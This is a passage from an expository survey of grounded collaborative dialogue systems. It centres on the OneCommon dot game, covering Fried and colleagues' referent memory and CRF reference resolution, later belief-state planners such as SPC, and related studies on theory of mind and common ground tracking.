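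Even much larger networks can fail to use information they contain. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed models playing games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. In four of five tests, the probes decoded hidden facts from the models' states more accurately than the models could state them. But altering those states only weakly affected the models' moves, and optimal play based on the decoded beliefs would have earned more in about 95% of games.

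A model may also keep no running record of the conversation for a probe to find. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models short texts about objects moving between seven boxes, ending with a question about one box. Probes applied at the last word were almost 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in that box, but less than 30% accurate at identifying which box each mentioned object was in. The models seem to gather the relevant information once they reach the question, instead of updating a record after every sentence. These texts were not conversations, but if a dialogue model works the same way, a probe that checks its state after each turn could miss facts that the model would retrieve correctly when asked.

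## A recurrent memory over grounded referents, 2021

In their 2021 system for OneCommon, Fried and colleagues gave each of the seven dots in the system's view its own memory vector. After every message, the system updates all seven vectors according to which dots the message mentioned. This design specifies where the system keeps information about each dot, whereas a probe searches a network's state for a fact about the conversation that the network was not designed to store in any particular place.

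The idea came from DynoNet, which kept a vector for each school, company or name in the mutual-friend game. DynoNet's matching program could find "columbia" in a message by its spelling, but dots are harder to track because spelling doesn't show which dot a player means by "the dark one". The 2021 system has to resolve a reference before it can record a mention, so errors in reference resolution also become errors in memory.

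The earlier OneCommon baseline also had a reference module, but Udagawa and Aizawa used it only in training, to help train the parts of the network it shared with other modules. Its output had no effect during a game, which helps explain how the baseline could write "I see that" when its reference module had found no dot. The new system uses the resolved referents to update its memory, decide what to mention next and word its reply.

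### From a message to sets of dots

If the partner asks whether the system can see "a large black dot to the left of the three grey dots", the system first uses a tagger from Udagawa and Aizawa's work to find the referring expressions, "a large black dot" and "the three grey dots". A recurrent network then reads the message in both directions and gives each expression a vector. This vector draws on the words at both ends of the expression and on the end of the message, so it can include information from "to the left of", which is in neither expression.

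Each expression could pick out any set of the seven dots, including none, which makes 2⁷ or 128 possibilities. The baseline decided on each dot separately and often ended up with the wrong number of dots. Fried and colleagues used a conditional random field (CRF), a model that scores a complete answer instead of its separate parts. Here a complete answer assigns one set of dots to every expression in the message. Its probability is

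P(*r*₁, …, *r*_K) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ Σ_{d in rₖ} φ(*d*) + ψ(*r*ₖ) + ω(*r*ₖ, *r*ₖ₊₁) ] )

where *r*ₖ is the set assigned to expression *k*. The system adds up the scores for an answer, applies the exponential function, and divides by the total for all possible answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. Small neural networks produce the three kinds of score, called potentials, and all of them take the words of the message into account:

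- φ measures how well a single dot fits an expression. A dark, large dot should score well for "a large black dot". This potential also reads the dot's memory vector.
- ψ measures how well a whole set fits. One part compares the dots in pairs by position, size and shade, which helps with "a line" or "a triangle". Another part looks at the average properties of the set and the number of dots in it, so a set of two should score badly for "the three grey dots".
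- ω measures how well the sets for two successive expressions fit together. It compares their positions, sizes and shades, which is how the system can make use of "to the left of".

For example, suppose the system sees two equally large black dots, one on each side of the three grey ones. Each has a φ of 2 for "a large black dot". If ω adds 1 for the dot on the left and subtracts 1 for the dot on the right, the totals are 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so if every other answer has a negligible score, the left dot gets a probability of 88% and the right one 12%.

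Two expressions have 128 × 128, or 16,384, possible answers, and three have more than two million. The system doesn't have to list them all, because ω links only neighbouring expressions. It can use dynamic programming, which computes a running total for each of the 128 sets at one expression and carries those totals forward to the next.

In a version of the system without the referent memory, adding ψ and ω to score whole sets raised exact match from 44.3% to 76.2%. The earlier method of predicting the number of dots had reached 54.9%, and people agree with each other 86.9% of the time. Fried and colleagues did not repeat the tests that showed the older system made almost no use of position, so we don't know how much of the gain came from understanding directions.

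These figures come from a fairly easy version of the task, in which the system sees the same dots as the person who wrote the expression. During a game, it has to interpret a partner who has a different view of the dots. The version without memory had an exact match of 65.2% on that task.

### How the memory changes

Once the system has resolved the references in message *t*, it updates the memory vector *M* of each dot *d*:

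*M*ₜ₊₁(*d*) = RNN(*M*ₜ(*d*), ι(*d*, *r*ₜ))

The RNN is a gated recurrent unit, and each memory vector has 64 numbers. The system applies the unit to each dot separately, using the same weights. The function ι (iota) returns just four numbers, which describe how the latest message mentioned the dot.

To compute them, the system first assigns each expression a 1 if its referent includes the dot and a 0 if it doesn't. It then takes the maximum and the average of these values over all the expressions in the message. In the question about the black dot and the three grey ones, the black dot belongs to the first referent but not the second, so its maximum is 1 and its average is 0.5. A dot in both referents would get 1 and 1, and a dot in neither would get 0 and 0.

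The other two numbers are the same maximum and average, computed from a different reading of the CRF. The first reading takes the single most probable answer for the whole message. The second considers each dot and expression separately and selects the dot if it is more likely than not to belong to the referent. The two readings usually agree when one answer is much more probable than the others, but they can differ when the probabilities are closer. If "the dark one" has a 40% chance of meaning one dot, 35% of meaning a second and 25% of meaning a third, the first reading selects the first dot, while the second selects none because no dot exceeds 50%. The memory can therefore receive a rough signal that the answer is uncertain. Fried and colleagues also tried giving the memory the probabilities themselves, but the yes-or-no values worked slightly better in early experiments.

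An example with three dots and a memory of one number per dot shows how mentions accumulate. The system has Ann's view, with a black dot at the top and two grey dots below it. It writes that it has a black dot with a grey one below it on the left. Its partner answers, "Yes, let's take the grey one."

All three values start at 0.2. If a message mentions a dot, let the candidate value be 0.9 and the gate 0.7, so the dot's value after the first message is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. If a message doesn't mention the dot, let the candidate be 0 and the gate 0.1, so the value falls by 10%.

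| Dot | At the start | After the system's message | After the partner's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, black | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Lower left, grey | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Lower right, grey | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The partner's words fit both grey dots. But when the system resolves "the grey one", its memory holds 0.69 for the left dot and 0.18 for the right, and φ can use that difference to favor the dot already under discussion. The update then raises the left dot's value further, which helps when the system makes its final choice. In the real system, the gates and candidates are learned and depend on the old values, and none of the 64 numbers has a fixed meaning.

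Indexing the history by object makes it easier to combine evidence from several messages. Udagawa and Aizawa deliberately did not link expressions across messages in their annotation, because "that" in a reply may refer to a different dot from the one the other player described. The system does not need such links, because if it resolves "a large black dot", "it" and "the one on the left" to the same dot, it stores all three mentions in the same vector. A model with a single recurrent state would have to learn to connect the mentions and preserve that connection through everything the players wrote in between.

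The four numbers in ι leave out much of what DynoNet stored. They include neither the words of the message nor who wrote it. "Let's take the grey one" and "let's not take the grey one" have the same effect on the grey dot's vector if the system resolves both expressions to that dot. Since the players take turns, the order of updates hints at who mentioned what, but the features do not mark it. The system also keeps an ordinary word-level recurrent state, which has to supply the missing information.

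### From the memory to a reply

After resolving the partner's references, the system sets a confirmation variable to "not applicable" if the message contained no referring expression, "yes" if every expression resolved to at least one visible dot, and "no" otherwise. For the question about the black dot and the three grey ones, the value would be "yes" if the system resolved the first expression to the black dot and the second to only two of the grey ones. If it found the black dot but none of the grey ones, the value would be "no".

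This variable helps the system avoid agreeing to descriptions it can't match with anything, as the baseline tended to do. But none of its values can represent Ben's answer to Ann, that he could see the black dot and one of the grey ones but nothing on the right. The variable also lasts only one turn, since the system recomputes it after the partner's next message and doesn't store it in the referent memory.

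The next module selects the dots to mention. It produces a series of vectors, one for each expression in the reply, and determines after each whether to stop. It bases these vectors on the word-level state, the confirmation variable and the average of the seven memory vectors. A second CRF, built like the first but with its own weights, then turns the series into sets of dots. For the question above, the result might be the black dot alone.

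A writing module turns that plan into words, such as "Yes, I see that. Let's select the black one." It receives the dots' visual features, the planned referents, the confirmation variable and the word-level state, but not the referent memory, which affects the wording only through the choice of what to mention.

The game ends when the writing module produces a selection marker. A choice module then gives each dot a φ score based on the word-level state at the end of the dialogue, the dot's appearance and its memory vector. It doesn't use ψ or ω because it chooses a single dot. The model therefore uses the memory to resolve references, choose what to mention and make the final selection.

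### Rescoring a message by simulating a listener

A message can be fluent and truthful but still useless, such as "Let's select the grey one" when three grey dots are under discussion. To avoid such messages, the system generates many candidates and checks whether its own reference resolver can recover the intended dots from each. Fried and colleagues call this pragmatic generation. It builds on the Rational Speech Acts theory, in which a speaker chooses words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them.

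For planned referents *r* and a message *u*, the score is

L(*r*, *u*) = P_M(*r*)^0 × P_U(*u* | *r*)^0.001 × P_R(*r* | *u*)^0.999

P_M is the probability the mention module assigns to the plan, P_U is the probability the writing module assigns to the wording, and P_R is the probability that the resolver recovers the plan from the wording. The exponents are the weights Fried and colleagues used, and they make the score depend almost entirely on the resolver, which simulates the listener. P_M has a weight of zero, and making P_U a thousand times larger raises the score by less than 1%.

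The first two modules still supply the candidates. The system starts with the most probable plan and samples 100 messages for it. If the best one scores at least 0.8, the system sends it. Otherwise it tries the next plan, up to 20 plans in total, and if no message reaches 0.8 it sends the highest-scoring one it has found. Rescoring can therefore change which dots the system talks about as well as how it describes them. If it cannot clearly single out one of three similar grey dots, it may propose the black one instead.

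Evidence from other tasks suggests that this method helps people understand a program's instructions. *Learning Grounded Pragmatic Communication* (Fried, 2021), a doctoral dissertation that includes the OneCommon system, describes programs that write instructions for moving through a virtual building or rearranging objects. In one case, the ordinary program wrote "walk forward four times", while the version with a simulated listener also named the intersection where the walker should stop. Across four tasks, simulating a listener raised the share of instructions that people followed correctly by 12 to 46 percentage points.

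In those tasks, the program had access to the surroundings in which the person would carry out the instructions. In OneCommon it has access only to its own seven dots, so its simulated listener interprets descriptions using the system's view instead of the partner's. If Ann's system proposes "the big black one", the simulated listener will find the right dot, even when Ben has a second big black dot that Ann can't see. Fried and colleagues acknowledge that their resolver "can only approximate whether the referents are identifiable by the partner", though it still improved results in self-play.

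### What the memory added

Fried and colleagues trained every module on the 5,191 successful human dialogues with annotated referents. They also trained versions with components removed to measure what each component contributed. They divided the dialogues into ten parts and trained ten copies of each version, testing each copy on dialogues left out of its training. The version without the referent memory keeps the word-level recurrent state, so comparing it with the full model measures what a memory indexed by dot adds to an ordinary memory of the conversation.

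| Version | Predicting a player's final choice | Exact match, writer's own view | Exact match, partner's expressions | Predicting the next referents | Self-play, four shared dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, reimplemented | 69.3% | 35.0% | – | – | 50.7% |
| No memory, no ψ or ω | 71.6% | 44.3% | 41.8% | 4.8% | 42.3% |
| No memory | 70.9% | 76.2% | 65.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| With memory | 83.3% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 31.1% | 58.5% |
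| With memory and rescoring | – | – | – | – | 62.4% |
| People | 90.8% | 86.9% | – | – | 65.8% |

The memory raised accuracy on the final choice by 12.4 percentage points, closing more than three fifths of the gap to human accuracy, but improved exact match by only 2 points. As in PhotoBook, most expressions probably contain enough description to identify their referent without any history, so only a minority, such as "it" or an ambiguous "grey one", benefit much from the memory. The final choice, however, depends on what the players have settled on, which may not be apparent from the dots.

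In the table, adding ψ and ω improved exact match by 32 points but did not improve accuracy on the final choice, which went from 71.6% to 70.9%. The system had become much better at working out which dots the players were talking about, but the choice module couldn't benefit because it had no access to those answers. Accuracy on the final choice rose sharply once the memory carried them forward. The earlier baseline's weak correlation between resolving references and choosing correctly may have had a similar cause, since its reference module's answers also went unused.

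But this also complicates the interpretation of the ablation, because removing the memory takes away both the history of mentions over several turns and the choice module's only access to the resolved referents. Players often name the chosen dot in their last message, so a version that passed on only that message's referents, with no memory of earlier ones, might achieve a good part of the gain. Fried and colleagues did not test such a version, so the 12.4 points are an upper limit on what remembering earlier turns contributed to the choice, at least within this design.

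The size of the memory is less likely to explain the improvement here than it was for DynoNet. The memory adds only 7 × 64, or 448, numbers to a system that already has two word-level recurrent networks with 512 units each, one for reading and one for writing. Some of the improvement could still come from the extra capacity. However, the system already had enough room to store a conversation but lacked a reliable way to store which dots the conversation had been about.

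The memory also helped predict which dots a person would mention next, raising exact match from 23.5% to 31.1%. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because a player can usually continue in several sensible ways. The gain is perhaps the best sign in the corpus results that the memory holds useful information before the end of the game. That information can help a system keep discussing the same dot or avoid describing the same group again.

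In self-play, Fried and colleagues ran 1,000 boards for each number of shared dots. The memory raised the success rate from 52.6% to 58.5% with four shared dots, from 67.1% to 71.6% with five, and from 84.1% to 86.8% with six. Rescoring added another 3 to 4 points, raising the rates to 62.4%, 74.7% and 90.9%. With six shared dots, two copies of the system did better than the coached human pairs, who had won 87.0% of their games.

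Self-play rewards any habit that both copies share, so these gains may not come from better communication. Rescoring, for instance, favours dots that are easy to single out. Two players who both tend to choose conspicuous dots will match more often even if they misunderstand each other's messages. The results don't separate this effect from the benefit of clearer descriptions.

### 718 games with people

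To test the system with human partners, Fried and colleagues collected 718 complete games on 100 boards with four shared dots. They randomly paired online workers with the full system including rescoring, with the reimplemented baseline, or with another worker. The workers took a tutorial and could not select a dot during the first minute. They earned 30 cents for a game and 15 more for winning.

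Fried's dissertation reports that workers won 30.6% of their games with the baseline and 46.0% with the new system, a relative gain of 50%. Pairs of workers won 45.0%. If the games were split about evenly among the three kinds of partner, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. The new system's lead over the baseline is then too large to attribute to chance, but its one-point lead over human pairs is not.

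Matching human pairs is also a modest result, because these workers won only 45% of their games with each other, whereas the coached workers who produced the OneCommon corpus won 66%. Players who silently chose their darkest dots would match on about 40% of boards with four shared dots, so a 46% success rate is possible even with a lot of misunderstanding.

The system's success with people also depends on which people it plays with. When Fried and colleagues restricted the comparison to workers with higher overall success rates, the new system kept its lead over the baseline. When they selected workers who did well with other people, those workers did substantially worse with the system than with each other. Part of this gap comes from the selection method, since keeping only workers who won all their games with other people guarantees human pairs a perfect record. But a good partner should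 also do better with more skilled players. *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* retested the system with new workers in 2023 and found that it won 55.6% of its games, with its success staying about the same as its partners' skill increased.

The biggest gap in the human evaluation is that nobody played with a version of the new system that lacked only the memory. The system also differed from the baseline in its CRF, its planning of what to mention, and its rescoring, so the memory's contribution to the 15-point gain is unknown. The self-play result can't replace that test, because a change can help in self-play and hurt with people, as hiding the dots' movement did in Dynamic-OneCommon.

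Fried and colleagues looked at individual games and found the new system's descriptions more varied and generally more accurate than the baseline's, but still simpler than people's. One person in their sample asked, "is one on top of the other? if so pick the top one". This one message checks a detail, makes a conditional proposal and implies that the player has recognised the partner's description. People also added details about the same dot over several turns without repeating themselves.

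The system could be much clumsier. In one losing game, its partner described a large grey dot with three smaller dots around it, and the system said it didn't have that dot. The partner then described a medium-sized light grey dot towards the middle, and the system answered, "yes, let's pick the larger one". It was unclear what that dot was supposed to be larger than, and the two players selected different dots.

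### Mentions without acceptance

A high value in the referent memory means that the players seem to have mentioned a dot, but they may not have agreed on it. If the partner's grey dot in the three-dot example had been outside the system's window, the system would still have matched "the grey one" to the lower-left dot among its own. It would have raised that dot's value from 0.69 to 0.84, exactly as it did when the partner meant that dot, even though the players were talking about different dots.

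Even when the system and its partner mean the same dot, the memory has no entry for whether the partner accepted what the system said about it. In one winning game, the system described a group of three dots and its partner wrote "yes me too". This is the sort of positive evidence that Clark and Brennan thought people look for. But the reply contains no expression that picks out a dot, so the referent memory records no new mention. The word-level state does process the "yes", and the network may have learned to use it, but like any ordinary recurrent state, it doesn't explicitly connect the "yes" to the three dots.

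The memory is also based on predictions that are often wrong. With the memory in place, the system resolved 67.0% of the partner's expressions exactly, so for about one expression in three it included a dot that didn't belong or left out one that did. The GRU receives these errors in the same way as correct predictions, except for a slight sign of doubt when the two readings of the CRF disagree. Later mentions can outweigh a mistake, but the system has no operation like the repair in Traum's scheme for withdrawing it. If the partner writes "no, I meant the other one", the system can at best record a mention of the other dot.

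This memory cannot represent dots that only the partner can see. If a partner described three tiny dots in a row and a person found no match, the person might remember the row, because it would suggest that the partner's window extends in a direction where their own does not, and that dots on the opposite side of their own window are less likely to be shared. In the same situation, the system can only record that the message mentioned none of its seven dots.

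The memory also doesn't estimate whether the partner can see a dot that the system has mentioned. In the example Fried and colleagues use to introduce their system, it first says that it has two large light grey dots with a smaller, darker one nearby. The human partner replies, "I have one large lightest grey dot in my entire view", which implies that the partner probably can't see one of the two. The system repeats, "I have two large light grey dots". A record of mentions would not have shown that anything had changed, since both of the system's dots were still under discussion.

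Some of the same researchers examined this weakness in a later paper, *Modeling Perspective-Dependent Ambiguity in Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*. Chiu, Zhao and colleagues describe the 2021 system as relying on an egocentric heuristic, a psychologists' term for interpreting language mainly from one's own perspective. They quote a game from the human evaluation in which the system wrote that it had one large black dot by itself and asked whether its partner had it. The partner answered, "Yes, I do have that." The system proposed choosing that dot, but the two players selected different ones because the description fitted a different dot in each view.

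In that exchange, the system needed to consider that its partner might have a different large black dot, and to ask about something nearby before proposing a choice. The exchange seemed complete, since the system presented a description, the partner gave evidence of understanding it, and both acted on the proposal. All the mentions would also have pointed to a single dot in the system's memory, provided it resolved "that" and "that one" as expected. More accurate reference resolution would not have helped, because the system's interpretation was correct for the dots in its own view.

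People make this mistake with each other too. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) examines recordings in which one person guides another along a route on a map, although their maps differ slightly. It records separately what the speaker and the listener took each of about 13,000 expressions to mean. Complete misunderstandings were rare, but the two interpretations systematically diverged when a landmark appeared a different number of times on the two maps, even if the conversation seemed to be going smoothly. Separate records for the two participants reveal such cases, which a memory with one vector per dot and one point of view cannot represent.

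Fried and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They suggested that future systems might infer the partner's view and use it when choosing what to say, and they expected more explicit reasoning under uncertainty and planning over several turns to help. In the dissertation, Fried adds that the method treats communication as one speaker conveying a meaning to one listener in a single utterance, whereas people build common ground through longer collaborations.

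## Explicit estimates of what the partner sees and knows, 2021 to 2025

The 2021 system for OneCommon could store the fact that the players had discussed a large black dot, but it could not represent uncertainty about whether its partner was looking at the same one. Some of the same researchers later built systems with a belief state, an explicit probability distribution over what the partner can see. Each of the seven dots in the system's view is either inside or outside the partner's view, so the belief state assigns a probability to each of 2⁷ = 128 possibilities.

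A belief state can use answers that add little to a memory of mentions. If the partner says "no" to a question about a pair of dots, every possibility in which the partner sees both becomes less likely. The belief state also covers dots that nobody has mentioned, such as the fourth dot at the edge of Ann's window.

### Allowing for dots the system can't see

In 2022 Chiu and colleagues built a planner that starts with all 128 possibilities equally likely and updates them with a model of how partners answer. A partner who sees the described dots should say "yes", but one who doesn't may also say "yes" because dots outside the system's window happen to fit the description. The planner can't observe those dots, so it averages over what they might look like, treating three sizes and three shades as equally likely.

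When the players share four dots, the partner also sees three that the system doesn't. If we simplify by assuming that each dot is equally likely to be any of nine kinds, the chance that at least one of the three fits "a large black dot" is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30%. The chance that the three include matches for both dots in a pair of different kinds is only about 7%.

Suppose the system thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner sees what it is about to describe, and that a partner who does see it says "yes" 95% of the time. After a "yes" to the single dot, Bayes' rule gives

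0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

The same calculation for the pair gives 0.94. In the game where the 2021 system asked about its large black dot and received the answer "Yes, I do have that", a belief state would have given it a good reason to ask about a neighbouring dot before proposing a choice.

Chiu and colleagues tested the planner in self-play with four shared dots, letting the two copies exchange exact symbols instead of sentences. The copies won 85.2% of their games. A version that ignored the partner's unseen dots won 77.0%, so accounting for those dots raised the success rate by about 8 points. Both versions beat the 65.8% success rate of the coached human pairs, but the humans had to use language. The planner also took about ten turns per game, compared with the humans' five, and Chiu and colleagues attribute much of its success to this difference.

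The planner's advantage over the 2021 system was much smaller on messages from human games. Chiu and colleagues had each system propose what to mention next at 2,341 points in recorded dialogues, then used a simulated partner to check whether the description would lead to the wrong dots. The planner made 43 such errors and the 2021 system made 49. They suspect that the 2021 system did well partly by repeating what the human players had already mentioned.

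The planner was not yet ready for human partners. When the researchers used the 2021 system's writing module to put the planner's plans into words, the module made many errors because the plans were unlike anything in its training data. Fixed sentence templates produced descriptions that people found too hard to understand.

### From a sentence to a belief state

*Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* describes a successor, SPC, that can play with people. It handles each turn in three stages, called reading, planning and writing.

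In the reading stage, GPT-4 translates the partner's message into fragments of code. Suppose SPC has asked about a triangle of dark dots and the partner replies, "Yes, is there a small grey one below it?" GPT-4 classifies the message as a follow-up question, identifies the earlier turn it refers to, and writes conditions for one new dot, which must be small, grey, and below the dots from that turn. A template assembles these fragments into a full program, which searches the dots in SPC's view and returns every set that meets the conditions.

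SPC stores the candidate sets from each turn, so "it" can refer to something from well before the last message. SPC therefore has a record of referents as well as a belief state. Generating only the fragments took 5 seconds per message, compared with 18 for the whole program, and was right 86.7% of the time instead of 84.0%. But these figures come from messages that SPC wrote itself, which are far more regular than what people type.

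If several sets of dots fit the message, SPC keeps the most compact one, meaning the set that fits in the smallest circle. It then updates its belief state with Bayes' rule:

P(*z* | *x*) ∝ P(*x* | *z*) × P(*z*)

Here *z* is one of the 128 possible sets of shared dots and *x* is the set the partner mentioned. P(*z*) is the probability before the message, and P(*x* | *z*) comes from a model of what a partner would mention if *z* were the shared set. At the start of the game, SPC assigns a high probability to neighbouring dots being either both shared or both unshared, because a window covers one continuous area. A "yes" about one dot therefore also raises the probability that the partner sees the dots around it. The shortcut of keeping one set discards SPC's uncertainty about which dots the partner meant. If SPC picks the wrong set, it becomes more confident about the wrong dots.

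The researchers wrote much of SPC by hand, including the starting probabilities, the model of the partner and the functions that the generated code calls. One function, for example, counts a dot as small if its size is below −0.3 on the game's scale. But a person who calls a dot "small" may be comparing it with the others in their own window, which SPC doesn't account for. Hand-written functions also have the same weakness as slots, in that a designer has to foresee what people will say.

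### Choosing the most informative question

SPC decides what to ask by calculating expected information gain, which is how much it can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all the possibilities. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a question *y*, the expected gain is

H(*z*) − E[H(*z* | *y*, answer)]

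where E stands for the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose there are two dots, *a* and *b*, and the partner always answers correctly. The system gives a probability of 0.5 to the partner seeing both, 0.2 to only *a*, 0.1 to only *b*, and 0.2 to neither. The entropy is 1.76 bits. If the system asks whether the partner sees both, there is a 50% chance of a "yes", which would leave no uncertainty. A "no" would leave probabilities of 0.4 for only *a*, 0.2 for only *b* and 0.4 for neither, with an entropy of 1.52 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is half of 1.52, or 0.76 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

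| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Do you see both dots? | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| Do you see *a*? | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| Do you see *b*? | 0.6 | 0.97 bits |

With a reliable partner, the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict, so the system asks about both dots. Asking about *a* would be a quicker way to win this small game, because the players need only one shared dot and that question has a 70% chance of finding one immediately, compared with 50% for asking about both. Information gain counts everything learned about the partner's view, including parts that don't matter for the choice. In real games, fewer unseen dots will fit the description of a pair by accident, an advantage of asking about both that this example leaves out.

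Once SPC estimates that its chance of success is above 80%, it stops asking questions and proposes a dot. It writes all its messages, such as "Let's select the medium size and grey color one," from three templates. In one game, its human partner rejected three pairs in a row and SPC rejected two of the partner's descriptions. SPC then recognised a pair that the partner described, checked for a third dot below and to the right of it, and proposed a dot from the pair. Both players selected that dot.

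A system can also use uncertainty to decide when to speak. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), agents that prepare food together keep a probability distribution over who is doing which task and send a message when its entropy rises above a set threshold.

### Results with people and in self-play

The researchers recruited 19 online workers to play on boards with four shared dots, the hardest setting. Each worker played with another worker, SPC or the 2021 system. The self-play results come from 200 games per system.

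| Player | Success with a person | Games with a person | Turns per game with a person | Median words per message from the person | Success in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC | 68.8% | 96 | 7.8 | 4 | 84.0% |
| 2021 system | 55.6% | 117 | 6.6 | 8 | 63.5% |
| Another person | 67.6% | 74 | 5.0 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4 with two example games | – | – | – | – | 19.0% |

SPC's success rate in games with people was 13 percentage points higher than the 2021 system's. Each success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 26 points. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the games as independent, but the same few workers played many of them. SPC's one-point lead over human pairs could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with SPC being more than 10 points better or worse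 than a human partner.

The workers who won most often with other people also won more often with SPC, while the 2021 system's success rate hardly changed with its partner's skill. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if SPC succeeded only by favouring conspicuous dots. The most skilled workers still did better with each other than with SPC, but selecting workers for their success with other people exaggerates that gap, as it did in the 2021 evaluation.

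People also wrote shorter messages to SPC, with a median of 4 words compared with 14 when they played with another person. SPC kept asking yes-or-no questions, which seems to have made the conversation more like an interview than an exchange between equals. The researchers suspect that the games took more turns because these short replies gave SPC less information.

In self-play, SPC's success rate was 15 points higher than with people. Two copies of SPC share templates and a cut-off for "small", so they avoid many of the misunderstandings that a person can cause. GPT-4 playing by itself did far worse than the 40% that two silent players would achieve by choosing their darkest dots. It tended to agree too readily and select a dot without checking, even though its games lasted more than nine turns. GPT-4 was much more useful within SPC, where it interpreted every message and a separate program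 kept track of what the answers implied.

### What the belief state contributed

The 13-point improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the belief state, because SPC also uses different methods to interpret messages, choose questions, write sentences and decide when to stop. The researchers did not test a version that lacked only the belief state, either with people or in self-play. The closest evidence is the 8-point effect in the 2022 planner's symbolic games, but that experiment compared two versions with a belief state, only one of which allowed for unseen dots.

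Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested some of these components separately in a version of Battleship. A captain looks for ships hidden on a grid and can ask yes-or-no questions of a spotter who sees the whole board. They gave language models a belief state over possible boards and tested several ways of using it. They scored each captain from 0 to 1 on how accurately it targeted the ships.

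When the program chose the most informative of several questions that Llama-4-Scout had suggested, the share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2%, but the model's score rose by less than 0.03. Its score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 when the belief state also determined where to shoot and whether to ask another question. GPT-4o improved similarly, from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help and did not gain significantly from either better questions or better shots, perhaps because it was already doing similar reasoning internally.

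These results resemble the 2021 ablation in OneCommon, where resolving references more accurately improved the final choice only after the memory carried the answers forward. They suggest that weaker models gather information they can't use, and that an explicit record can make up for this. But the spotter sees everything, so the captain only has to estimate where the ships are, and the experiment doesn't test whether estimating a partner's knowledge helps.

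### Asking players what they believe

OneCommon doesn't ask players what they think their partner can see, so its human games provide no record of those beliefs to compare with a system's belief state. *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) collected this information directly. It recorded 100 games in which two people worked together to make a particular block in Minecraft, communicating by typing. Each player had only part of the recipe and might lack a tool that the other had.

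Every 75 seconds the game paused and each player answered three questions about what they or their partner had already made, knew how to make, and were making at that moment. The questions were paired, so if one player had to say whether their partner had made blue wool, the partner had to say whether they had made it themselves. Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground.

Players agreed about completed tasks roughly 80% of the time throughout the game, since they could often see the results. Agreement about the partner's current task rose from about 12% at the start to over 60% by the end. When players disagreed about the current task, they had usually exchanged fewer messages in the 75 seconds before the question. This fits the idea that people have to talk to keep track of each other's intentions, though players who coordinate well may simply talk more.

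Two players can give matching answers without having common ground in Stalnaker's sense. If one player quietly watches the other make blue wool, their answers match, but the player who made it may not know that the other knows. They are in much the same position as Fred and Barney after Betty emailed them separately.

Bara and colleagues also trained networks to take one player's place and predict the other player's answers from the first player's partial recipe, the video and the chat. The best F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.54 for completed tasks, 0.49 for knowledge and below 0.09 for the current task, which had 21 possible answers. The best network for completed tasks used only the video, and adding the chat reduced its score from 0.54 to 0.44. The drop may be due more to the small number of games available for training, about 60, than to a lack of information in the chat. For the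 current task, the networks did not improve over the course of a game as the human players had, and Bara and colleagues suggest that a system should ask its partner instead. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) builds on the same game to study how players work out the missing parts of the plan.

### Tracking what a group has accepted

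A player can know what a partner sees and intends without the two having agreed on anything. Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied the grounding status of each claim, the fourth of Ann's records, in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*. They used recordings of ten groups of three people who had to work out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale. Each group knew the weight of one block at the start.

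The system sorts claims into three lists, called banks. The first contains open questions, such as whether the blue block weighs 10 grams. The second contains claims for which someone has offered evidence, and the third contains facts the group has accepted. A classifier labels each relevant remark as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt. A statement moves a claim from the questions to the evidence, and an acceptance moves it from the evidence to the facts.

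In one recording, a participant puts the red and blue blocks on opposite sides of the scale and says they look "fairly equal". Another answers, "yeah, I suppose", and the system records as a fact that the blocks weigh the same. It can also draw conclusions from accepted facts. If the group already knows that the red block weighs 10 grams, the system adds that the blue one does too. When the first participant later says that both blocks weigh 10, the second replies "wait, let's see". The classifier should label this a doubt, so that the claim stays in the evidence bank until somebody accepts it. None of the OneCommon memories could distinguish a claim still in doubt from an accepted one.

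Khebour and colleagues compared each bank with one built from human annotations, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over the ten groups, the overlap was 0.57 for evidence and 0.43 for accepted facts. When they combined the two banks, the overlap rose to 0.89. The system therefore usually had the right claims but often misjudged whether the group had accepted them.

Even the 0.89 depends heavily on human annotation, because in this test the system looked up the content of each remark in the human annotations. It mainly had to work out whether each remark was a statement, an acceptance or a doubt, and its classifier did this poorly, with a weighted F1 score of 0.61. Of the 271 annotated remarks, 195 were statements, so labelling every remark a statement would score about 0.60 on the pooled data without ever recognising an acceptance.

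Acceptance is hard to recognise because people express it in many ways. The classifier mistook the new statement "yeah they're together" for an acceptance, and the acceptance "so okay" for a statement. Human annotators often disagreed too. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using gestures and actions along with speech helped in some groups, and raised the average overlap for accepted facts from 0.30 to 0.43.

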